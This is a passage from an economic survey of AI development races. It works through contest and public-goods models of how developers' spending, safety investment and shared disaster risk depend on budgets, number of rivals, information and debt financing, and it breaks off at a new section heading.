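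The authors call this result striking and say they know of no close parallel or convincing explanation. Bergstrom and Varian's condition seems to explain much of it. With the project totals held fixed, each developer's investment in a project rises linearly with its budget, at the same rate for every developer.

Every developer invests in every project if and only if the developer with the smallest budget invests in the project with the lowest ratio of a to b. That developer does so if the first unit it invests there would earn more than its rate q.

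In one of their examples, four players have budgets of 15, 14, 3 and 1, and five projects have returns of 10, 9, 8, 3 and 2, with 1 from outsiders in each. The two largest players invest in all five projects, the third skips the last one, and the smallest skips the last two. Their equation also gives the totals for four equal budgets of 8.25, where nobody skips anything:

| Project return | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
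| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invested, equal budgets | 10.7 | 9.57 | 8.43 | 2.72 | 1.57 |
| Invested, budgets of 15, 14, 3 and 1 | 10.7 | 9.54 | 8.40 | 2.74 | 1.65 |

The largest budget is fifteen times the smallest, but the worst project gains only 5% and the others change by less than 1%. A developer that leaves a project was investing little there, so its exit has little effect. Without the outsiders' money, no developer would leave a project. Each would divide its budget in proportion to the projects' returns, and the totals would depend only on the sum of the budgets.

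### Developers who respond at different rates

The errors so far, except those caused by developers dropping out, come from curved responses and grow with the square of the differences. If responses are straight lines with different slopes, the error is larger. Moving an amount e of the characteristic from one developer to another changes supply at the old total by e times the difference between their slopes, and the total changes in proportion, so halving the transfer only halves the error.

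A shortage of chips can make the condition fail. Suppose A, B and C are racing, and A would like to spend about 31 units but can get only 20. Total spending is then 60.5 instead of 66.7. Lowering C's cost-prize ratio by 0.001 raises the total to 62.8, but lowering A's by the same amount changes nothing, because A is already buying all it can get. Without the shortage, both changes would have had the same effect on the total.

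#### Private benefits from giving

In the example of shared safety research, developers cared only about total research, not about who paid for it. But a company may gain more from its own research than from others', perhaps because its staff learn from the work or its reputation improves. Faias and colleagues describe a 1989 model by James Andreoni in which people who give to a shared good also benefit from giving itself, an effect economists call warm glow. Andreoni applied the model to charities in 1990 and used it to estimate the effects of possible policies.

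Suppose each unit that a developer contributes counts twice for that developer, so that its payoff is (w − g) × (G + g), where w is its budget, g its contribution and G total research. Its best contribution is then (2w − G)/3, instead of w − G when each unit counts once. With three developers and budgets of 40 each, total research is 40. Moving budget from one contributor to another still doesn't change this total, because for a given G, each developer's best contribution changes by two thirds of any change in its budget.

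However, taxation is no longer neutral. If the government takes 5 from each developer and spends the 15 on research, private contributions fall by 12.5 and the total rises to 42.5, whereas the total didn't change in the original example.

Now suppose that the first developer cares only about the total, as before, while the other two also get the private benefit. With budgets of 40 each, research is 35, of which the first developer pays 5 and the others 15 each. Moving 5 from the second developer to the first raises research to 35.6, and moving 5 the other way lowers it to 34.4. This agrees with Andreoni's result that a transfer raises the total if and only if the recipient is more altruistic than the giver, meaning that the recipient cares more about the total, relative to its own gift, than the giver does. If the total is held fixed, the first developer puts all of an extra unit of budget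 into research, while the others put in only two thirds of it.

A transfer equal to an eighth of a developer's budget changes research by less than 2%. This small effect could still matter to a regulator deciding which company should receive a research grant.

#### Leaks to rivals

Developers also learn from one another's work. Suppose a fifth of every unit that A spends also counts for each of its rivals, because A publishes its methods or because rivals can study its products. One more unit from A adds 1 to its own input and 0.2 to the input of each of its two rivals, so it adds 1.4 to the sum of all inputs, Z. A's best share of Z is then (1 − kZ)/1.4, while its rivals' best shares are still 1 − kZ. A's share therefore changes less with its own costs than its rivals' shares do with theirs.

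| Whose spending leaks | A spends | B spends | C spends | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | 31.1 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| A's | 22.3 | 19.1 | 11.5 | 52.9 |
| C's | 29.1 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 60.4 |
| Everybody's | 17.8 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 38.1 |

Total spending depends on whose spending leaks. It is 7.5 lower if A's leaks than if C's does, because A spends more and so has more to leak. If everyone's spending leaks equally, distribution independence holds again. The race is then a lottery contest with a prize of 57.1 instead of 100, because part of what each developer buys helps its rivals. Total spending is 38.1, the same as for three identical developers with the same average cost and the same leaks. An analyst can therefore ignore how costs are distributed when leaks are equal, but not the leaks themselves, which cut spending by 43%.

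#### Secret budgets and separate funds

Budgets and costs were common knowledge in all these examples. Barbieri and Malueg study contributions to a shared good when incomes are random and each contributor knows only its own. In their model, if the government taxes incomes proportionally and returns the expected revenue in equal amounts, total contributions can rise or fall, even when the set of contributors stays the same. AI developers keep many of their figures secret from each other, so neutrality results that assume full information may be unreliable for them.

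Neutrality can also fail when developers support separate research funds. Faias and colleagues report a result by Cornes and Itaya about contributors who support different shared goods. Suppose developer 1 pays for a fund that studies how models work internally, developer 3 pays for a fund that tests models for dangerous abilities, and developer 2 pays for both. If money moves from developer 1 to developer 3, developer 1 gives less to the first fund and developer 3 gives more to the second. Developer 2 can keep both totals the same by shifting contributions from the second fund to the first. If nobody paid for both funds, the first would shrink and the second would grow.

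### What more developers do to the error

Independent mistakes average out when there are many developers. If each developer misses its best spending by about 20% in a random direction, total spending is typically off by about 12% with three developers and about 2% with a hundred. *Independent mistakes in large games* (2000) studies games where payoffs depend on a player's own action and one total. It finds that independent mistakes generally stop affecting the equilibrium as the number of players grows if payoffs change smoothly. They may continue to matter if payoffs jump, as in some games where people can benefit from a shared good without paying for it.

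Errors caused by inequality don't average out in this way. When the total depends on 1/V, holding the average prize fixed overstates the total by a fraction of about s²/V², where V is now the average prize, regardless of the number of developers. With r = 0.5, the error grows with the number of developers. The total rises by a fraction equal to the variance in unit costs, divided by their squared average, times about 0.75 with two developers, 1.1 with three, and nearly 2 with very many.

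The effect of dropping out grows the most, because even a small disadvantage keeps a developer out of a crowded lottery contest. The table shows the results when unit costs are evenly spaced between 0.8 and 1.2 and every prize is 100.

| Developers | Total calculated from the average cost | Actual total | Number active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 3 |
| 11 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 7 |
| 101 | 99.0 | 113.4 | 21 |

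Using the average gives the correct total with three developers but is off by 13% with 101. As the number of developers grows, the total depends more on the strongest of them and less on the average. It approaches 125, the dropout point of a developer with a unit cost of 0.8. Shared research follows a similar pattern. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's 1988 proof that only the richest contribute when there are many potential contributors.

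In very large contests, total spending may not be the right quantity to look at. Azrieli and Chambers study contests with a continuum of players, where a player wins if its performance, which depends on effort and luck, is above a cutoff. The cutoff adjusts so that the number of winners matches the number of prizes. Suppose luck matters little and one player in ten can win. If all the players spend 10, the cutoff is near 10, and a player who spends 15 is almost certain to win. If half spend nothing and half spend 20, the average is still 10, but the cutoff is near 20, and a player who spends 15 almost always loses.

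Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced AI models, so inequality causes smaller errors than it would with many competitors, and individual misjudgment causes larger ones. AI developers also read many of the same forecasts and buy chips from many of the same suppliers. If they all overestimate the prize by 20%, total spending in the lottery contest is 20% too high, however many developers there are.

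## Adding safety spending and a shared risk of disaster

In the races described so far, the losers forfeit only what they spent. Much of the concern about AI is that a race could cause a catastrophe that harms every developer, including those that spent little. In some models, the chance of a catastrophe rises with developers' spending. In others, each developer chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down.

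### When more spending means more danger

Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−qX), where X is total effective spending and q measures how dangerous each unit is. With q = 0.002, a total of 50 carries a 9.5% chance of disaster and a total of 100 carries 18%. If the disaster happens, nobody wins the prize, and developer i also suffers a *disaster loss*, Dᵢ, such as the value of its existing business. With a unit cost of 1, its payoff is

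e^(−qX) × V × xᵢ/X − (1 − e^(−qX)) × Dᵢ − xᵢ.

One more unit of spending raises the developer's chance of winning, as before. It also lowers the chance that there will be a prize to collect, and it raises the chance of suffering the loss. Setting the gain from that unit equal to its cost, and multiplying through by e^(qX), gives

V(X − xᵢ)/X² − qVxᵢ/X − qDᵢ = e^(qX).

For a given X, both xᵢ and Dᵢ enter this condition linearly, and their coefficients are the same for every developer if all the prizes are equal. The model therefore passes the linearity test for distribution independence. Solving for the developer's spending gives

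xᵢ = [X − X²(e^(qX) + qDᵢ)/V] / (1 + qX).

Adding this up over n active developers and dividing by X leaves one equation, in which the losses appear only as a sum:

1 + qX = n − X × (n × e^(qX) + q × sum of the Dᵢ)/V.

With three developers, a prize of 100 and losses that add up to 300, X is 48.7. The left side is then 1.097, as is the right side, 3 − 48.7 × (3.307 + 0.6)/100. There is only one solution because each developer's share of the total falls as the total rises.

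| Disaster losses | Spending | Total | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 18.7 each | 56.2 | 10.6% | 11.0 each |
| 100, 100, 100 | 16.2 each | 48.7 | 9.3% | 4.7 each |
| 50, 100, 150 | 18.4, 16.2, 14.1 | 48.7 | 9.3% | 11.2, 4.7, −1.8 |
| 0, 0, 300 | 20.6, 20.6, 7.6 | 48.7 | 9.3% | 17.7, 17.7, −21.3 |

Without any danger, the three developers would spend 66.7. The risk of losing the prize lowers this to 56.2, and losses of 100 each lower it further to 48.7. To estimate the danger, an outsider needs to know the average loss, but not which developer has the most to lose.

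The losses reduce spending so little because each developer counts only its own. At a total of 48.7, one more unit raises the chance of disaster by 0.18 percentage points. For a developer with a loss of 100, that adds only 0.18 to its expected loss, compared with the 1 it spends on the unit. The three developers' combined expected loss rises by 0.54, and the formula leaves out losses to everyone outside the race.

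In the last row, the third developer expects to lose 21.3 but still spends 7.6 because, unlike in the lottery contest, staying out wouldn't protect it. If it spent nothing while the others still spent 41.1, the chance of disaster would be 7.9% and it would expect to lose 23.7. It would stay out only if its loss from a disaster were above about 640, and any increase beyond that wouldn't change the total.

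The total is independent of how disaster losses are distributed among developers only if their prizes are also equal. Suppose the prizes are 80, 100 and 120, and only one developer has a disaster loss, of 300. The total is 46.2 if that developer has the smallest prize and 48.8 if it has the largest, because a developer with a larger prize is less sensitive to the same loss.

The disaster loss affects spending only because a developer's own spending adds to the risk. If the chance of disaster were 9.3% whatever anyone spent, the expected loss would be fixed, and total spending would be 60.5 whether the losses were zero or a million. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result in a race where each side fears being second to reach AGI. The shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium conditions, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't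 make anyone more cautious.

### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

In a lottery contest, total spending rises with the number of developers, so danger rises too if it grows with total spending. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result with the industry's total resources held fixed. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same resources are divided among more firms, more of them go to speed.

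A small model with the same ingredients shows why. Suppose n firms together control a fixed pool of resources, and the chance of disaster equals the fraction of the pool that goes to speed. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed. If every firm has a prize of V and a disaster loss of D, the fraction that goes to speed in equilibrium is

(n − 1)/n × V/(V + D).

The first factor is the fraction of the prize that developers spend in the lottery contest. When V and D are equal, two firms put 25% of the pool into speed, three put in 33%, and four put in 37.5%. A firm that moves a unit from safety to speed gains a better chance of winning from its rivals, and it can gain more when its rivals' combined share of the race is larger.

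With V and D both at 100, two racing firms expect a payoff of 12.5 each, and three expect −11.1 each. Three firms race anyway, because a firm that put everything into safety while its two rivals kept racing would expect −22.2. The same situation arises above the critical market size in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

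At that same market size, extra resources change their effect on the risk of doom. The small model reproduces this if firms also dislike waiting, with *a* = 10 as in Loury's race:

| Firms | Resources of each firm | Fraction going to speed, and chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 27.7% |
| 2 | 40 | 26.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 31.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 32.3% |

With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so each firm has a reason to hurry. Once they are fast, speeding up further gains them little, and most of the extra resources go to safety. With three firms, AGI is bad for each of them on average, so each would like to delay it. But the faster the race, the less one firm can delay AGI by holding back, so each holds back less. In both cases extra resources bring AGI sooner. They have little effect on risk in this example, and adding a third firm affects it more than quadrupling resources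 does.

This small model is aggregative, and it passes the linearity test for disaster losses. The split of the pool between firms doesn't matter, as long as each firm can cover what it wants to spend on speed. The split would matter if the risk depended on the winner's own safety spending rather than the whole pool's. A fixed pool is a strong assumption for an industry whose capital spending has nearly tripled in two years. The assumption fits better for inputs that money can't quickly increase, such as experienced researchers.

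### Buying both performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much compute as they like and divide it between performance and safety. Both follow power laws:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in a lottery contest. Its safety is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. If θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the outcome is safe only if none of them does. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The prize is 1, and every developer suffers a loss if a disaster happens.

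Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. Their results hold in the computed cases but are not proven in general.

They find that when two developers are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a developer doubles its compute for both purposes. Its safety level is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), which is more than 1 if θ is below α/β and less than 1 if it is above. Dearer compute has the opposite effect, since developers buy less of everything. For an example, let α and β be 0.5, A be 10, B be 1 and each disaster loss be 1:

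| θ | Chance of a safe outcome at a compute price of 0.1 | At a price of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| 1.5 | 86.5% | 87.3% |

Doubling the price changes safety by at most two percentage points here, and the direction depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues point to early evidence that safety scales with compute on some benchmarks, but that evidence doesn't measure how the difficulty grows with capability.

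Cheaper compute has a different effect if only one developer gets it. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a developer valued performance for its own sake, it would keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

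In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer is better only in some cases. If that developer is cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it is better when its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is cautious because it would lose more from a disaster, subsidising its less cautious rival is often better. Helping the cautious developer pushes the rival to cut corners on safety, whereas a cautious developer that falls behind sacrifices less safety to catch up.

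The model isn't aggregative in the sense used so far, because a developer's payoff depends on two totals, total performance and the combined chance that nobody causes a disaster. It also fails the linearity test. Even when θ = 0, meaning performance doesn't interfere with safety, each extra unit of a developer's disaster loss adds less safety than the one before. With the same parameters and a compute price of 0.1, two developers with losses of 1 each reach a safe outcome 79.2% of the time. If one has a loss of 2 and the other has none, the figure falls to 76.5%. The same shift would have no effect in the model where risk rises with total spending.

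### A leader that can afford to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without spending. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is high, differences in capability tend to be large compared with the score a team can gain by skimping on safety.

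A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if another team's AI works, where E is the *enmity* between teams. At E = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at E = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × E. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so it costs the amount divided by n. The gain and the cost are equal when

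s = μ/(nE),

or 1 if that is more than 1. If teams know only their own capability, c, each chooses s = c/(nE − E + 1), again up to 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the added risk of disaster as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/E, so the leader chooses Δ/E and wins. When the top two teams are almost equal in capability, both take almost no precautions.

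The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. For example, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first against two rivals than against one.

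In the table, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Ignorance is always safest in their model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67% if everyone knows everything and 78% if each team knows only about itself. *Information Hazards in AI Races* considers races in which a small lead doesn't always decide the winner. Revealing capabilities can make such a race less intense if the teams turn out to be far apart, or start a race to the bottom if they are close, so the original result is not a general argument for secrecy.

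The highest score wins, so the model isn't aggregative, and an outsider learns little from the sum of the teams' capabilities. Suppose everyone knows that three teams have capabilities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is then 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the capabilities are instead 1.8, 1.7 and 1.0, the sum is still 4.5, but the chance of disaster is 90%.

An unequal race is therefore safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a leader with a wide margin can take care and still win, but more dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's, because the leader gets further. Real races presumably have both effects, and neither model shows which is larger.

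### When the least careful developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies developers that are already in the market with rival products. Each one chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. A looser AI is a stronger product, and a stronger product has a better chance of winning under Tullock's rule. A catastrophe happens if the loosest AI goes beyond a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Because the danger depends only on the loosest AI, a developer that is stricter than a rival can loosen its own AI to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger.

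All developers therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if some value winning far less than others. The developer that values winning most determines how loose the restrictions can get, because if it has no reason to loosen them beyond the common level, no other developer does either.

There can be many such common levels. One of them is for everyone to remove all restrictions, because a single careful developer wouldn't make anyone safer. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, which he considers a natural one to settle on. Suppose the danger rises in proportion to looseness, and let v be the value of winning to the keenest developer, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe, p, satisfies

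p/(1 − p) = r × v × [(n − 1)/n²] / (1 + v/n),

unless this would take the developers past the point where no restrictions are left. With v = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good:

| Developers | r = 3 | r = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

If a small advantage decides the race, developers accept a large risk of disaster, even though they fear disaster much more than they want to win. The danger is also greatest with two developers, although Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more firms make the race riskier. The lottery contest helps to reconcile the two results, because when a third developer joins, each one spends less but total spending rises. The third developer therefore makes the race more dangerous if the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It can make the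 race safer if the danger depends only on the developer that goes furthest, because each has less to gain from going further.

Polborn's model is not distribution-independent, because only the largest v matters. With three developers and r = 3, values of 0.1 each give a 6.1% chance of catastrophe, while values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which have the same sum, give 8.7%. The model is also not aggregative, because a developer's payoff depends on the loosest AI as well as on everyone's combined strength.

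In Polborn's main model, loosening restrictions costs developers nothing. He also considers a version in which they pay for their strength, which is closer to a spending race. Developers that value winning about equally still all choose exactly the same level of strength, but one that values winning much less may choose a lower one.

### Safety that customers pay for

Developers also make models safer because they lose customers when models are unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. In the paper, one provider sells a model to several competing firms. The provider can collect data to make the model safer for everyone, and each firm can collect data to make its own version safer.

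A firm's own data fits its use better than the provider's data does, so n data points from the provider count as only n^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is less than 1. Each firm has a target level T of effective safety data and collects T − n^ρ points itself, or none if n^ρ is more than T.

Suppose T is 40 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 100 points, they count as 10, and each firm collects 30. If it collects 900, they count as 30, and each firm collects 10. Each firm's model ends up with 40 in both cases. The model becomes safer than the firms would have made it only when the provider collects more than 1,600 points.

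The provider's safety spending therefore replaces the firms' spending one for one in effective terms until the firms stop spending, much as government money replaced private money for shared safety research. It never makes the final product less safe. Each extra point from the provider replaces less than one point of each firm's spending, but with many firms, the combined cuts can exceed what the provider adds. If 20 firms each cut 10 points in response to the provider's first 100, total safety spending falls by 100 points.

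A safer product causes fewer accidents, so it costs less to run and wins business from rivals. Unlike in a race towards a shared disaster, competition therefore leads the firms to collect more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit. With three firms, moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs that fall in inverse proportion to the data, the target is about 29% above that level. The provider may do too little safety work, because its access fees recover only part of what that work is worth to the firms.

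In Tsoy's approximate solution, a firm's choice depends on the provider's data but not on what the other firms collect. The model is aggregative only in a trivial sense, because firms don't respond to a total. If the firms' data costs differed, the test would fail, but only by a little. If the firms have the same accident costs, the target T is proportional to one over the square root of the cost of data, so data costs of 0.8 and 1.2 raise the average target by 1.5% compared with costs of 1 each.

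### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who argue that a pause is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view and rejects it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this description is wrong if the chance of disaster is large enough.

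The essay models two sides that each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. The winner gains W and the loser loses W, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability p, which costs both sides an amount L. With W = 100 and L = 900, one side's expected payoffs are:

| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only this side builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
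| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −45 | −140 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −180 | −260 |

At 5%, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side prefers to build only if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner. It is then an equilibrium for neither side to build, but also for both to build.

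The change happens where building alone stops being worthwhile, at p = W/(W + L). This threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Fudenberg and Koh find the same structure, in which firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop.

The essay's condition doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race. The essay is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that stops has no way to respond if its rival builds in secret. The fear of losing explains why a side races when it expects its rival to race, but not why it would break a pause that it expected the rival to keep. The loss from a disaster affects whether a side would be the first to build, but not whether it would build once its rival is building,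 because the disaster is then equally likely either way.

The conclusion is different in the model where risk rises with total spending. If three developers would each lose 10,000 in a disaster, which is 100 times the prize, they still spend 3.2 in total in equilibrium. This brings a 0.6% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of −31 for each. They would all be better off if nobody spent anything, but that is not an equilibrium, because a developer whose rivals spend nothing can win the prize by spending a tiny amount, which adds only a tiny risk.

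The disagreement is about whether a developer can win without taking a large risk. The essay assumes it can't, which seems right for a race to a superintelligent system. In the everyday market for AI, however, a slightly better model can win customers while adding very little danger, so a pause there would need enforcement even if everyone feared a disaster.

The result also depends on whose AI can cause the disaster. The essay assumes that only the winner's can, but its author notes in the discussion below the essay that if a loser's AI can also be dangerous, stopping may be the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose that when both sides build, each AI causes a disaster independently with probability p, as in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model. Joining a race then adds to the danger, and a side prefers to stay out whenever p is above W/L. With L at 9 times W, the game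 is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10% and a stag hunt when p is between 10% and 11.1%. When p is higher than that, neither side wants to build.

The essay is least convincing about the payoffs. It cites AI company heads who have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation is possible by their own estimates. But at 10%, that requires them to weigh a disaster at least nine times as heavily as a win. A company that can lose only what its shareholders own may weigh the two about equally, in which case cooperation is possible only if the chance of disaster is about 50% or more. A reader of the essay also pointed out that someone who expects a superintelligent AI to save them from ageing could value winning very highly.

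Even in a stag hunt, each side has to be sure that the other has stopped, and the essay treats verification as the hard part. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and tempting. *Against racing to AGI* adds that one side's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, an effect that a one-shot game leaves out. A government that acts on the assumption that it is in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore bring about the race it expected.

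## Modelling spending that unfolds over time

In most of the models above, each developer makes only one choice. Real AI developers release one model after another, and each can see roughly how far its rivals have got before it decides what to spend on the next. Their spending then depends on the *lead* (how far one developer is ahead), which a one-shot contest leaves out.

In 1983 Fudenberg and three co-authors introduced patent races with several stages. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, trace later research to two designs that Harris and Vickers proposed in 1987. In one, the first player to win a set number of stages takes the prize. In the other, a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead.

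### A race to win two stages

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 with a unit cost of 1. Each stage is a lottery contest, and the first to win two stages takes the prize. Such races are easiest to solve backwards from the final stage.

If each developer has won one stage, the next stage decides the race. It is then an ordinary contest between two developers, so each spends 25 and expects to gain 25.

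Now suppose A has won one stage and B none. A gets 100 if it wins the next stage. If it loses, the race is level, which is worth 25 to A, so A gains 75 by winning the stage rather than losing it. B gains only 25 by winning, because it would draw level instead of losing the race. The stage is therefore a lottery contest with prizes of 75 and 25. The cost-prize ratios are 1/75 and 1/25, so total spending is 1/(1/75 + 1/25) = 18.75, of which A spends three quarters. A's position is worth 25 + 75 × 0.75² = 67.2, and B's is worth 25 × 0.25² = 1.6.

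The winner of the first stage moves to the position worth 67.2 and the loser to the one worth 1.6. Each developer spends a quarter of this 65.6 difference in that stage.

| Stages won by A and B | A spends | B spends | Total | A's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 87.5% |
| 1 and 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50% |

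Developers spend the most when they are level. After losing the first stage, B cuts its spending by about 70%, although its costs and the prize haven't changed, and A can then spend less too. This is the discouragement effect that Drugov and Ryvkin questioned for players of unequal strength. Here the developers start equal, and luck in the first stage is enough to cause the effect. According to Deng and colleagues, Klumpp and Polborn explained the influence of New Hampshire's early presidential primary in the same way.

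The race costs 64.1 on average. The first stage costs 32.8 and the second costs 18.75. The third costs 50 but takes place only a quarter of the time, so it adds 12.5 on average. A single contest for the same prize would cost 50.

### Whether a lead lasts

Deng and colleagues prove that even a very long race does not use up the whole prize, as long as somebody could win it after a finite number of stages. Under the lottery rule, total spending is less than 1 − (1/4)^m of the prize, where m is the smallest number of stages in which a player could win. For the race to win two stages, this limit is 94%, well above the actual spending of 64%.

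The limit approaches 100% as races get longer, but spending need not. In a tug-of-war, total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large the required lead. Under the lottery rule, spending is 50% of the prize if a developer needs a lead of one stage, 62.8% if it needs two, and 63.2% if it needs three, and it hardly rises for larger leads.

Spending stops rising because a small lead is already enough to discourage the developer that is behind. Suppose a developer has to get ten stages ahead to win a prize of 100:

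| Lead | Leader spends | Other developer spends | Leader's chance of winning the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 98% |

With a lead of two, the leader still has eight more stages to gain, but its rival has practically given up.

This happens when only the number of wins counts, so that an early win is worth as much as a late one. If a player instead has to win several stages in a row, one loss wipes out the lead, so a player who is behind has good reason to continue. When two wins in a row are required, the developers spend 68.4% of the prize. Deng and colleagues prove that this fraction approaches 100% as the required number of wins grows. They get the same result for a long tug-of-war that restarts at random moments. In general, spending comes close to the full prize if and only if each player is almost certain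 to be in a weak position at some point in the race.

Spending in an AI race therefore depends largely on whether a lead tends to grow. A developer whose models help to build their successors might pull away, and both sides would then spend less. If new methods keep making old advantages worthless, the race could stay close and expensive for a long time. Deng and colleagues give Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as examples of leaders whose advantages faded when the technology changed.

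The players in Deng and colleagues' model earn nothing until the end, so the 2.8 in the table probably understates what a trailing AI developer would spend. Real developers sell each model during the race, and Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which prizes for individual stages keep weaker players competing. Their analysis also covers only two players, although they expect the main lessons to hold for more.

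### Borrowing to get ahead

Developers in these races spend their own money, but in *The AI investment race*, the Bank for International Settlements working paper, firms also borrow and hold stakes in each other. The paper puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level. As in a lottery contest, firms competing for the few dominant positions invest too much because each ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. An early start helps, so firms commit capital before they know how much the technology will earn, which makes overinvestment riskier.

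The lottery contest with three developers illustrates the danger. Each spends 22.2, and two of them win nothing. Suppose each borrowed 60% of its outlay, or 13.3. If the losers can sell their hardware for 70% of what it cost, each sale raises 15.6 and the lenders get their money back. But AI hardware is specialised, and its natural buyers are other AI companies, which may be in trouble at the same time. If both losers sell at once and the price drops to 40% of cost, which economists call a fire sale, each sale raises 8.9 and each lender loses 4.4. The lower price also reduces the value of any hardware the winner has pledged as security for its own loans.

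Companies that own parts of each other can spread the losses further. A chip maker might buy shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment. The working paper's network analysis, which uses company accounts and disclosed deals, finds that one firm's failure can cause others through such links, especially when the network is concentrated. The analysis can't include deals that companies keep private.

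In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts, rushing to invest early makes a bust more likely, and only a very productive technology can sustain the boom. The same total investment can therefore be much riskier in one industry than in another. If three developers pay for 66.7 of hardware out of profits, a disappointment costs their shareholders money, but if they borrow most of it, their lenders and suppliers may fail as well.

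### Deploying first at an expected loss

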